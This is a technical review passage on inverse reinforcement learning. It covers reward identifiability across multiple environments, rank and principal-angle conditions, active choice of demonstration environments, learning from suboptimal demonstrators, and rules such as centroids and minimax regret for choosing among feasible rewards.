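The observer then makes it impossible for the agent to leave the best and worst states. In every other state, the agent can stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $p$ and to the best state otherwise. If it stays, it values the state at least as highly as the gamble. The observer halves the possible range of $p$ after each choice, approaching the probability at which the agent would be indifferent. This probability gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to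 best.

With 100 states and a target error of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the whole procedure takes about 21 environments: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven for the gambles. Only the added constant and the scale of the reward remain unknown.

The procedure should also tolerate small mistakes, although Amin and Singh don't discuss this. An agent that loses little value from any starting state can choose wrongly only when its two options are nearly equal, so a wrong choice shifts the estimate only slightly. This is much better than the square-root relation in the linear-quadratic example. This tolerance requires the agent's losses to be small compared with the range of its rewards, so a nearly indifferent agent would still mislead the observer.

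Most experimenters can't impose arbitrary transition laws. For an observer with a fixed list of environments, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule, which picks the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in the volume of candidate rewards, whatever the agent does. If the best possible strategy can guarantee a certain reduction with $n$ environments, the greedy rule gets within $\epsilon$ of that reduction using at most $n\ln(V/\epsilon)$ environments, where $V$ is the initial volume.

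The experiments tested several methods on 10-by-10 mazes in which one square had reward 10, five had reward 1 and the rest had none. The baseline was Ng and Russell's tie-breaking rule, applied to 100 separate mazes with a range of settings. Even the best combination, chosen after the results were known, was off by more than 5 on average for some square's reward.

### A rank test for soft-optimal controllers

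For soft-optimal controllers, two environments can be enough even when the reward depends on actions. Suppose two experts have the same reward and temperature, but different transition laws $P_1$ and $P_2$ and perhaps different discount factors. Each expert's policy gives a formula for the reward in terms of that expert's unknown soft values. Setting the two formulas equal gives

$$v_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}P_1(s'\mid s,a)v_1(s')-v_2(s)+\gamma_2\sum_{s'}P_2(s'\mid s,a)v_2(s')=\alpha\log\frac{\pi_2(a\mid s)}{\pi_1(a\mid s)}.$$

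The observer knows the right-hand side. If he can solve these linear equations for the values, he also has the reward.

Cao and colleagues proved that the reward can be recovered up to a constant if the two environments are "value-distinguishing", meaning that the left-hand side can be zero for every state and action only if $v_1$ or $v_2$ is constant. Adding a constant is then the only change to the reward that is undetectable in both environments.

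This condition is hard to check as it stands, because it refers to all possible functions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. Let $E$ be the matrix that copies each state's value to every action available there, and let $P_1$ and $P_2$ now stand for the matrices of transition probabilities, with one row for each state and action. With a common discount factor $\gamma$, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

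$$\operatorname{rank}\,[\,E-\gamma P_1,\;\; E-\gamma P_2\,]=2|S|-1.$$

The matrix has $2|S|$ columns, one for each unknown value, and its rank is the number of linearly independent columns. The rank is at most $2|S|-1$ because of the undetectable constant.

Rolland and colleagues ran this test on 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and five actions, and every one passed with the maximum rank of 35. A grid with 100 cells also passed when a random move replaced the agent's intended one 40 percent of the time in one environment and 20 percent in the other.

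Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if one is more patient than the other. This requires the same condition that makes a state-only reward unique in a single environment, but here the reward may depend on actions. The machine example satisfies this condition. However, the observer must know both discount factors precisely.

Some rewards can't be fully identified, however many experts the observer watches. Suppose a shopkeeper gets 5 extra units of reward on sunny days, whatever she does. She can't affect the weather, so her choices never reveal the bonus. Rolland and colleagues prove that a state variable which evolves independently of the actions and the other variables always prevents full identification of the reward. Not knowing about the bonus is harmless in any environment where the weather still evolves on its own, but it would matter if she could move to a sunnier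 town.

### Predicting behaviour without the full reward

An observer can predict behaviour in a particular new environment without identifying the reward completely, provided that every change to the reward he can't detect in the observed environments is also undetectable in the new one. Rolland and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient, and that a similar rank calculation checks it. Adding the new environment introduces $|S|$ more unknown values, and the condition holds exactly when the rank also rises by $|S|$.

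One experiment on inferring a reward from several environments used a windy grid with 400 states, where the state includes the agent's position and the current wind direction. The agent doesn't control the wind, so the reward is never fully identifiable. But once four experts with different wind distributions had been observed, further experts added no information, and the inferred reward gave the optimal policy under a new wind distribution.

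The result was similar in a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest, given its capital and a productivity level that changes on its own. With 20 levels of each, full identification would require a rank of 799, but the rank was only 552. Even so, observing two firms with productivity volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 was enough to predict the behaviour of a third with a volatility of 0.6. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, observing the two firms identified it exactly, with no unknown constant.

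All of these results assume that the observer knows the experts' policies exactly, but Rolland and colleagues allow for errors in the transition law. If the estimated transition matrices are off by at most $\epsilon$, the true environments still pass the test as long as the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix used in the test, which measures how close it is to failing, exceeds $\epsilon\gamma\sqrt{2|A|}$. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.01, this threshold is about 0.025. The condition doesn't cover errors in the policies, which can make the inferred reward badly wrong when the environments only just pass.

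### Two environments that point to the opposite reward

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, A and B, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and temperature 1. The true reward is 1 in B and 0 in A, and the controller is equally likely to start in either state.

In the first environment, the controller moves to A with probability 0.75, whatever it does. In the second, it moves to A with probability 0.25, except that taking the first action in A raises this to $0.25+\beta$. Suppose the observer infers the negative of the true reward, −1 in B and 0 in A.

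In the first environment, the actions do not affect what happens next, so a soft-optimal controller chooses evenly under either reward. In the second, its actions have little effect if $\beta$ is small. With $\beta=0.01$, the controller takes the first action in A 49.8 percent of the time under the true reward and 50.2 percent under the reversed one. The expert's value loss under the reversed reward is therefore zero in the first environment and about 0.0001 in the second. Yet the pair passes the rank test for every $\beta$ above zero.

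In a third environment, the first action in A keeps the controller in A, and every other choice leads to B. A controller with the true reward stays in A only 21 percent of the time, while one with the reversed reward stays 96 percent of the time. Its expected total of the true reward falls from 9.4 to 6.4. Including the bonus for randomness, the value loss is 4.81, the figure that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report. (The transition law printed in their paper instead lets the controller reach A only by taking the first action in B, and would give a loss of about 1.14.)

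If the experts were exactly soft-optimal, enough data would reveal the true reward. The observer would need to see about 200,000 choices in A for 49.8 percent to be two standard errors below 50 percent.

More data won't help if the expert is slightly suboptimal. Suppose that in the second environment it takes the first action in A 50.2 percent of the time out of habit. Its value loss under the true reward is again about 0.0001. Because the pair passes the rank test, the reversed reward is the only one, up to a constant, that fits both policies.

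### The angle between two environments

The rank test only checks whether the two environments share any undetectable reward changes besides adding a constant. In the example they share none, but they come very close to sharing one, and principal angles measure how close.

Each reward is a point in a space with one coordinate for each state-action pair. The changes that the observer can't detect in one environment form a flat surface through the origin, with one dimension per state. After he has watched one expert, the true reward could be anywhere on a surface parallel to this one. A second expert in another environment gives another surface, and the true reward lies where the two cross.

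The first principal angle between two flat surfaces is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. The second is the smallest such angle between directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on. For two environments, the first angle is always zero, because both surfaces contain the direction that adds a constant to every reward. The second angle is above zero exactly when the pair passes the rank test.

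In the example, the sine of the second angle is about $0.64\beta$ when $\beta$ is small. The table shows how much the angle matters. In each row, the expert acts exactly as the model predicts, except that in the second environment it takes the first action in A too often, by 0.452 percentage points.

| $\beta$ | Second angle | Correct frequency of the first action in A | Inferred reward in B (true value 1) |
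|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.37° | 49.8% | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.8° | 47.6% | 0.81 |
| 0.75 | 36° | 28.6% | 0.97 |

The same small mistake reverses the reward when the environments are almost equivalent, but changes it by only 3 percent when they are very different.

### From small losses to a guarantee everywhere

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the second angle $\theta_2$ to bound the value loss in any new environment. All value losses here include the randomness bonus. Suppose each expert's value loss under the inferred reward is at most $\hat\epsilon$. The proof then has three steps.

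1. In each observed environment, the distance between the inferred and true rewards, ignoring shaping, is at most $\sqrt{2\hat\epsilon/\sigma}$. This is the square-root relation from the linear-quadratic example, and the constant $\sigma$ is small when behaviour responds weakly to the reward.
2. The inferred reward therefore lies within this distance of both surfaces. Two strips that cross at a small angle overlap in a long, thin diamond, whose far corners are $1/\sin(\theta_2/2)$ times as far from the centre as the edges of the strips. So the inferred reward is at most $\sqrt{2\hat\epsilon/\sigma}\,/\sin(\theta_2/2)$ from the true one, apart from an added constant.
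3. In any environment, the value loss is at most the squared distance between the rewards divided by $2\eta$, where $\eta$ measures how strongly the randomness bonus curves.

Putting these together gives

$$\text{value loss in any environment}\;\le\;\frac{\hat\epsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}.$$

The square in the last step cancels the square root in the first, so halving the experts' losses halves the bound. If the experts' losses are zero and the angle is nonzero, the inferred reward transfers perfectly, as in the results that assume exact policies.

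The difficulty is the size of the constants. Let $H=1/(1-\gamma)$, let $R$ be the largest possible reward, let $D$ be the largest distance between two possible rewards, and let $\nu$ be the smallest share of discounted time that any policy spends in any state. For a soft-optimal controller with temperature $\alpha$ below $D$, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that we can take

$$\eta=\frac{\alpha\nu}{H^2},\qquad \sigma=\frac{\nu\,e^{-2RH/\alpha}}{2D\,|S|\,|A|^{2+H}}.$$

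In the two-state example, suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 1. Then $H=10$, $R=1$, $D=4$ and $\nu=0.05$. Even if the environments were at right angles, the bound would multiply the experts' losses by about $2.5\times10^{18}$. With $\beta=0.01$, the factor is about $10^{23}$. The actual loss of 4.81 in the third environment is about 40,000 times the expert's loss, so the bound is extremely loose here. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that their constants are large and that they don't know how much they can be improved.

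The exponential term comes from rare actions. Two actions can differ in value by about $2RH$, and a soft-optimal controller takes the worse one with probability around $e^{-2RH/\alpha}$, so the action appears too rarely to show how bad it is. Halving the temperature $\alpha$, which makes the expert more deterministic, squares the exponential factor, so the $e^{20}$ in the example becomes $e^{40}$.

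If an expert's randomness instead follows the Tsallis entropy with parameter 1/2, the probability of a bad action falls only with the square of its disadvantage. This removes the exponential, but the factor at right angles is still about $3.5\times10^{12}$. An observer can't choose how an expert randomises, so this version helps only if the expert behaves that way.

### Reusing a reward in a similar environment

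If the observer has watched only one expert, a different angle matters. In a new environment, he wants the undetectable changes to be nearly the same as in the old one, so that the ones he couldn't rule out stay harmless. The largest principal angle, $\theta_{\max}$, has to be small. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the value loss is then at most

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\max\left\{\frac{2\hat\epsilon}{\sigma},\;D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}\right\}.$$

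The first term comes from errors in fitting the expert's behaviour, and better data can reduce it. The second remains even with perfect data. It contains $D$, so the observer again needs a limit on the size of the rewards.

Similar transition laws always have small angles between them, but dissimilar laws can too. In the first environment of the example, the controller moves to A with probability 0.75 whatever action it takes. If this probability were 0.25 instead, every angle between the old and new laws would be zero. Under both laws, actions have no effect on the next state, so the undetectable changes to the reward are exactly those that depend only on the state.

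This bound is also very cautious. It requires an angle of less than 0.07 degrees to guarantee a total loss below 1 in the two-state example, even with perfect data. A simpler bound in the paper's appendix, which doesn't depend on $\eta$, raises this limit to about 0.7 degrees.

### Experiments in a windy grid

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the effect of the angle on a six-by-six grid with four moves. With probability $\beta$, the wind pushed the agent one step further in a fixed direction. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Two experts were enough to identify the reward because the wind was not part of the state, unlike in the windy grid of Rolland and colleagues.

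The researchers drew ten random rewards, each giving plus or minus 1 to ten state-action pairs, and computed soft-optimal experts with temperature 0.3. They varied the wind strength from 0.01 to 1 and the number of recorded 100-step trajectories from 1,000 to a million per expert. They then used the inferred rewards in two new environments, one with a full-strength south wind and one without wind but with rotated moves, so that "right" moved the agent down.

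Stronger wind increased the second angle. As the angle grew, the inferred reward came closer to the true one and the value loss fell in both new environments, especially in the one with rotated moves. When the angle was small, the inferred reward depended heavily on the random starting point of the search, as expected when a wide range of rewards fits almost equally well.

The experiments also showed that the method needs a lot of demonstrations. This is consistent with the theory, in which the required number grows as $1/\hat\epsilon^2$. For two experts in an environment with two states and two actions, the theorem requires about 16 million trajectories from each expert to bring their average losses per step below 0.01 with 95 percent confidence.

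### Choosing where to watch next

If demonstrations are hard to obtain, the observer should collect them in the environments where they give the most information about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies an observer who chooses an environment from a fixed list for each new demonstration. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight or friction, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. The paper assumes that tasks have a fixed length and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

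For each environment, an information matrix $I_P$ records the curvature of the fitting loss. The number $u^\top I_P u$ measures how sensitive the expert's behaviour in that environment is to a change in the weights in direction $u$. The total information $I_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of these matrices over all the environments chosen so far. The estimated weights are accurate in directions where this total is large and uncertain where it is small.

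A new environment is worth observing if behaviour there depends on directions that the observer still knows little about. The paper therefore defines the information gain of an environment as the largest value of

$$\frac{u^\top I_P\,u}{u^\top I_{\text{total}}\,u}$$

over all detectable directions. Suppose there are two weights, and ten demonstrations in one environment have given 10 units of information about the first weight and 0.1 about the second. Another demonstration there would add 1 and 0.01, a gain of 0.1. An environment that gives 1 unit about the second weight and none about the first has a gain of 10, so the observer should go there next. After one demonstration there, its gain falls to 0.91.

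The value loss in an environment is at most its information gain times a factor that measures the overall uncertainty. The environment with the largest information gain is therefore both the most useful to observe and the one where using the current reward might lose the most value.

How informative each environment is depends on the true weights, which the observer doesn't know at first. The algorithm therefore starts with a warm-up, going through the environments in turn until its estimate of the weights is good enough to judge how informative each one is. After that, it chooses the environment with the largest estimated information gain and updates its estimate of the weights after each demonstration.

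With $n$ demonstrations, the worst value loss over the listed environments then falls roughly as $1/n$. The earlier guarantee for two experts falls only as $1/\sqrt n$, because halving $\hat\epsilon$ takes four times as many demonstrations. The new bound grows with the number of detectable directions but not with the number of environments on the list. If the observer kept taking the environments in turn, the proven bound would grow with the length of the list, because most of his demonstrations might come from environments that gave him no new information.

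This rate applies only after the warm-up, which can be very long. The warm-up's length depends on how much one pass through the list reveals about the least informative direction, and the observer can't calculate that without knowing the true reward. A nearly deterministic expert reveals little about its worst actions, which lengthens the warm-up for the same reason that it made the constants enormous. Environments outside the list have a further error that more demonstrations can't reduce. This error depends on how much the best policy there relies on directions that no listed environment reveals.

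### How much active choice helps

Experiments tested the algorithm on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each list had ten environments, and the observer received 100 demonstrations, a third of them during the warm-up. When all ten environments had the same undetectable changes, the choice of environment made no difference, and methods that copied the expert did about as well as reward inference.

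The table shows the worst value losses over 1,000 new environments, in hundredths, for two kinds of more varied lists. In the even lists, every pair of environments was very different. In the uneven lists, some environments were similar to each other and others differed from the rest.

| Method | Even lists | Uneven lists |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without a warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
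| Earlier active method by Buening and colleagues | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Environments in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

On the even lists, the number of environments mattered far more than the method of choosing them. On the uneven lists, active choice cut the loss by about a third compared with taking the environments in turn. Taking them in turn did hardly better than copying a policy from a single environment. With only one environment, copying the policy beat inferring the reward on both kinds of list.

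In another test, the observer chose among 100 randomly generated mazes, each with three goals. Active choice without a warm-up was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn was after 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations. The algorithm often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, a soft-optimal expert wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach have the same reward.

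Results in these tests were best without the warm-up, although the proof depends on it. The paper suggests that active choice may naturally begin with environments that reveal something new, which would make a separate warm-up unnecessary.

### When the experts are not exactly soft-optimal

The experts in these tests followed the assumed model exactly. For experts that deviate from it, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the misspecification by the largest difference, over all possible rewards, between the expert's performance and that of the policy the model predicts. If this difference is at most $\epsilon_{\text{mis}}$ for each of $K$ experts, their guarantees still hold with $\hat\epsilon+2K\epsilon_{\text{mis}}$ in place of $\hat\epsilon$. More demonstrations can reduce $\hat\epsilon$ but not $2K\epsilon_{\text{mis}}$, and the bound multiplies both by the same very large factor.

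*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* similarly shows that if the expert is suboptimal or the observer assumes the wrong temperature, the guarantees still hold with an additional error proportional to the expert's suboptimality under the assumed model.

If the observer's assumed temperature is wrong by the same factor in every environment, the inferred reward is wrong only in scale. The error does more harm if the expert is more careful in some environments than in others. Suppose the manager is less careful while her supplier delivers only used parts, so that her temperature doubles. She then runs a worn machine 62 percent of the time instead of 73 percent. An observer who still assumes temperature 1 concludes that running gives only 0.5 more than replacing, when the true difference is 1. He also concludes that a good machine is worth 2.7 more than a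 worn one, when the true difference is 3.7, even though he interpreted her behaviour in the original environment correctly.

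## Learning from demonstrators known to be imperfect

The guarantees for several environments treat an expert's mistakes as departures from the model, and these departures can greatly increase the error. Another approach allows for mistakes from the start by assuming only that the demonstrator's value loss is at most some number $\epsilon$. The observer keeps every reward consistent with that limit and doesn't model the demonstrator's biases.

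### How the set grows with the permitted loss

Let $J(\pi;r)$ be the expected total of reward $r$ under policy $\pi$. The feasible reward set for a demonstrator with policy $\pi$ is then

$$\Big\{r:\ \max_{\pi'}J(\pi';r)-J(\pi;r)\le\epsilon\Big\}.$$

With $\epsilon=0$, this is the set for an exactly optimal controller.

Suppose a woman repeatedly chooses between two actions and takes the first 90 percent of the time. The two rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, so the first reward minus the second, $g$, lies between −1 and 1. Her average loss per choice is $0.1g$ if the first action is better and $0.9|g|$ if the second is. If her average loss is at most $\epsilon$, then $g$ lies between $-\epsilon/0.9$ and $\epsilon/0.1$, within the limits of −1 and 1. The true value of $g$ is 0.5, so she loses 0.05 per choice on average.

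| Assumed bound $\epsilon$ | Gaps in the set | Contains the true gap, 0.5? | Contains the reverse, −0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 only | No | No |
| 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.2 | No | No |
| 0.05 | −0.06 to 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 0.1 | −0.11 to 1 | Yes | No |
| 0.45 | −0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.9 | −1 to 1 | Yes | Yes |

The constant reward has a gap of zero, so it belongs to the set for every $\epsilon$. If the observer assumes that the demonstrator is perfect, it is the only reward left in the set.

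The negative of the true reward is consistent with the demonstrations only when $\epsilon$, the allowed loss, is at least 0.45. This is the demonstrator's lead over the worst policy under the true reward, and it equals the demonstrator's loss under the reversed reward because reversing the reward makes the worst policy the best one. But sufficiently weak versions of the reversed preference are consistent with the demonstrations for any $\epsilon$ above zero, because a nearly indifferent person loses almost nothing by choosing wrongly.

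*Reward Compatibility* (2025) adds a lower bound, so that the loss must lie between $L$ and $U$. It also scores each reward by how far the demonstrator's loss falls outside this interval, and the feasible set contains the rewards that score zero. A positive $L$ excludes the constant reward. If we know the woman loses between 0.04 and 0.06 per choice, the gap is either between 0.4 and 0.6 or between −0.067 and −0.044. The set is much smaller, but it still includes some reversed preferences.

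### Adding less skilled demonstrators to an optimal one

A demonstrator's mistakes can provide information that perfect behaviour doesn't. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, considered an observer who watches one optimal expert and several less skilled ones, such as a professional racing driver and some amateurs. The observer knows which expert is optimal and that expert $i$ loses at most $\xi_i$ from any starting state.

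In the machine example, an observer who knew the values of both states and watched an exactly optimal manager could find only an upper limit of 0 on the reward for running a worn machine. He can also find a lower limit if he watches an apprentice who never replaces anything and knows that she loses at most 2. Starting from a worn machine, she makes the same mistake at every step, so with a discount factor of one half she loses twice as much as she would by making it once. Running a worn machine is therefore at most 1 unit worse than replacing its part, which puts the reward for running it between −1 and 0, and the true reward is −1.

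The general constraint follows from the performance difference lemma. Let $\zeta(s,a)$ be the value lost by taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Then for every starting state $s_0$,

$$\sum_s d_i(s\mid s_0)\sum_a\pi_i(a\mid s)\,\zeta(s,a)\le\xi_i,$$

where $d_i(s\mid s_0)$ is the expected discounted number of times expert $i$ visits state $s$. Only actions that the optimal expert avoids contribute to the sum. These constraints are linear in $\zeta$, so they are easy to check.

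A less skilled expert is most informative if she behaves very differently from the optimal one but loses little reward. She adds nothing if she behaves identically, or if the bound on her loss is so loose that no reward within the permitted range could violate it. The apprentice above never takes the part out of a good machine, so she reveals nothing about the reward for doing that. The observer also needs a tighter bound when mistakes are rare. An apprentice who ran worn machines only one time in ten would lose 0.125, and the observer would need a bound that small to learn as much as he did from the first apprentice.

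Poiani and colleagues also asked how many observations it takes to estimate the whole set. Their observer can choose any state and action, and sees a next state and one action from each expert. He wants every reward in the estimated set to be within $\rho$ of one in the true set, and vice versa, with probability $1-\delta$. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, sampling all of them equally often is enough if the total number of samples is about

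$$\max\left\{\frac{|S||A|\,(|S|+\log\frac1\delta)}{\rho^2(1-\gamma)^2},\ \ \frac{q^2|S|\log\frac1\delta}{\rho^2\,\pi_{\min}}\right\},\qquad q=\frac{\max_i\xi_i}{\pi_{\min}},$$

provided that $q$ is at most 1. Here $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest probability with which the less skilled experts take their actions. Under that condition no method can do better in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. For larger $q$, there is a gap between what the method needs and what the lower bound requires.

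The left-hand term is the amount of data needed to learn from the optimal expert alone, so adding experts never reduces the data needed in the worst case. The observer gets a smaller set, but may need more data to find it. With five actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the right-hand term can dominate only if $\pi_{\min}$ is below about 0.002, ignoring constants. The condition on $q$ then requires every expert's loss to be below 0.002 too, where each single reward lies between 0 and 1.

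### When no demonstrator is optimal

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not assume that any demonstrator is optimal. Each demonstrator $k$ has a declared bound $\epsilon_k$ on its loss, and the observer keeps the rewards under which every demonstrator's loss is within its bound. The rewards are non-negative and sum to 1, and losses are averages per discounted step.

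To check a reward, the observer looks for a number $v(s)$ for each state such that

$$v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)v(s')\quad\text{for all }s,a,$$

and such that, averaged over starting states, $(1-\gamma)v$ exceeds each demonstrator's average reward by at most $\epsilon_k$. The inequality makes $v$ at least as large as the best possible value, so no demonstrator can then lose more than its bound. All the conditions are linear, so standard linear programming can search the set.

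Kim and colleagues replace the assumption of optimality with the assumption that the declared bounds don't exclude any reward in a target set, where every reward in the set makes the true optimal policy best. A new demonstrator then shrinks the feasible set exactly when its loss under some remaining reward would exceed its bound. Using state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators didn't use is enough, if the bound is small enough. For example, if earlier demonstrators used ten state-action pairs and the new one spends 30 percent of its discounted time on others, any bound below 0.03 shrinks the set.

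They then bound the largest loss that the optimal policy could have under any remaining reward. This loss is at most a demonstrator's distance from the optimal policy plus that demonstrator's declared bound $\epsilon$. The distance is the summed difference in how often the two use each state-action pair. The observer can also use a mixture of demonstrators. The woman who takes the right action 90 percent of the time is at distance 0.2, so with $\epsilon=0.05$ the theorem gives a bound of 0.25, while the actual largest loss is 0.056.

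Another theorem is meant for cases where no demonstrator is close to optimal. Call a reward harmful if the optimal policy loses more than $\delta$ under it. Suppose that for every harmful reward there is a demonstrator $k$, and a reward $r'$ under which the optimal policy is best, such that:

- under $r'$, demonstrator $k$ loses between $\epsilon_k-\delta$ and $\epsilon_k$;
- the optimal policy's lead over $k$ is larger under the harmful reward than under $r'$.

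Under the harmful reward, demonstrator $k$ then does worse than the optimal policy by more than $\epsilon_k-\delta$, and the optimal policy does worse than the best policy for that reward by more than $\delta$. Demonstrator $k$ therefore loses more than $\epsilon_k$ under the harmful reward, so the observer can discard it.

Kim and colleagues describe this condition as sufficient coverage, but it requires much more than that. The optimal policy can't do worse than $k$ under $r'$, so it has to beat $k$ under the harmful reward as well. That is impossible if the harmful reward makes the optimal policy the worst one. In a problem with one state and one optimal action, a reward of 1 for some other action and 0 for everything else does this, and the optimal policy loses 1, the maximum possible. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing in such problems, however many demonstrators there are. The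 bounds may still exclude this reward directly, since the woman in the example would lose 0.9 under it.

A small set also doesn't guarantee a useful reward, because it always contains the constant reward. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline policy assumed to be much worse, such as acting at random. In the two-action example, this rule returns the largest gap in the set. It identifies the preferred action correctly, but the declared bound alone determines how strong the preference appears. The inferred gap is 0.2 when $\epsilon=0.02$ and 1 when $\epsilon=0.1$.

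This approach has a clear advantage over maximum likelihood when most demonstrators are bad. Suppose nine more people always take the second action and have declared bounds of 1, which exclude nothing. The feasible set is unchanged. But maximum likelihood with a soft-optimal model that gives all ten people the same temperature infers the opposite preference, because only 9 percent of their choices are the first action. Kim and colleagues prove that enough bad demonstrators can cause this even if the observer sets each person's temperature from their declared bound. The proof assumes that the observer treats the bad demonstrators as at least slightly better than random, since otherwise he would ignore them.

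The main experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals. Each demonstrator took the best route using only the portals it knew. The researchers recorded 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each demonstrator and measured how much the optimal policy would lose under the inferred reward. They averaged this loss over 20 maps.

| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 demonstrator | Feasible set, 20 | Maximum entropy, 1 demonstrator | Maximum entropy, 20 |
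|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each newcomer knows one more portal | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second row is impressive because no demonstrator in it knew more than one portal. But a constant reward would score zero, the best possible score on this measure, so the result doesn't show how well a policy trained on the inferred reward would perform. The researchers also declared the same bound of 0.1 for every demonstrator, whether they knew one portal or all 20.

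Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that required up to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a placeholder for the others. With all five demonstrators, the score learned by the feasible-set method ranked the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool 75 percent of the time, up from 64 percent with one demonstrator. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32 percent, worse than chance, which they attribute to fitting the reward to pooled data from demonstrators who were all suboptimal. The comparison isn't quite even, because only the feasible-set method received a baseline answer made up entirely of placeholders.

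### Choosing from the set

An observer who has to act needs a rule for choosing among the remaining rewards, or for acting without choosing one. The same rules apply whichever behavioural model produced the feasible set.

One way to choose among rewards that fit the demonstrations is maximum margin, the kind of tie-breaking rule that Ng and Russell used. If the demonstrator is optimal, a positive margin ensures that optimising the chosen reward reproduces the demonstrator's policy, which is enough for imitation. If the demonstrator is imperfect, the rule is risky because it favours rewards under which the demonstrator's mistakes were correct. Maximum margin also gives no guarantee in a new environment.

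Averaging over a set of rewards is less arbitrary. A policy's expected total reward is linear in the reward function, so the policy with the smallest average loss over the set is the best policy for the average reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, worked out this average, called the centroid, for the three standard behavioural models.

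The result depends on how the observer weights the rewards. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others. Lazzati and Metelli give an example with four deterministic policies, one of which is optimal for only a sixth of the rewards when the discount factor is close to 1. They instead give equal weight to all rewards whose state values and action losses stay within certain limits. When the expert is optimal, this gives every deterministic policy the same weight.

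The centroids then have simple formulas. For an optimal expert, the centroid assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's action and 0 to any other action in the states the expert visits. For a soft-optimal expert, it is the log-probability reward, up to scaling. If the behavioural model is right, optimising the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is optimal under the true reward. The observer can also estimate the centroid from demonstrations alone, without knowing the transition law.

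In a new environment, however, a centroid mostly rewards repeating the expert's actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested this in a grid where the arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction from before. The resulting policies still tended to repeat the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited. The formulas also don't cover cases where the observer knows only a bound on the expert's value loss.

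The third option is to choose the policy whose largest possible loss, over all the feasible rewards, is smallest. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) used this rule, called minimax regret, to plan with an incompletely specified reward. In the original environment, this policy's largest possible loss is never more than $\epsilon$, because copying the demonstrator already achieves that. In the two-action example with $\epsilon=0.05$, the minimax policy copies the demonstrator exactly, including the 10 percent of wrong choices.

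The rules differ more when the environment changes. Suppose the soft-optimal manager's supplier can now deliver only used parts. From her old behaviour, the observer knows that running a worn machine gives $-0.87+\tfrac12\big(v(\text{good})-v(\text{worn})\big)$ more immediate reward than replacing its part. If he also knows that a good machine is worth between 0 and 5 more than a worn one, the difference in immediate reward must be between −0.87 and 1.63. The true difference is 1. The table shows the total true reward under each rule, starting from a worn machine.

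| Rule | How often it replaces the part | Total true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Optimise the centroid | 100% | −4 |
| Copy the old policy | 70% | −3.4 |
| Minimise the worst loss over the range | 35% | −2.7 |
| Optimise the average over the range | 0% | −2 |

The centroid does worst because it weights positive and negative state values symmetrically, so the unknown term averages to zero. Averaging over the observer's range gives the best policy, but only because the middle of the range happens to be on the correct side. The minimax policy is the only one chosen to limit the loss if the middle is on the wrong side, and its loss is at most 1.13 anywhere in the range.

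Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended the minimax rule to other uses of a reward and proposed reporting the worst-case loss along with the decision. If this loss is large, the observer needs more evidence. They also developed an algorithm for estimating how much more reward one policy earns than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences that the set of possible rewards allows and returns the midpoint, so the error is at most half the range.

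In their example, a simulated person, Alice, valued three kinds of object on a road, and the observer had one demonstration and five comparisons. The true difference between two policies was 0.39. Rewards in the set gave differences from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.2, with a possible error of up to 0.82. An arbitrary reward from the set could have been off by as much as 1.64. Since the range includes zero, the evidence didn't establish which policy Alice preferred.

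With enough data, the algorithm's error gets as close as the observer wants to the best possible worst-case error. The proof assumes that at least one reward satisfies every constraint with room to spare. It therefore does not cover an exactly optimal demonstrator whose loss is bounded by zero, because no reward can give the demonstrator a loss below zero. The less room there is, the more data the guarantee requires.

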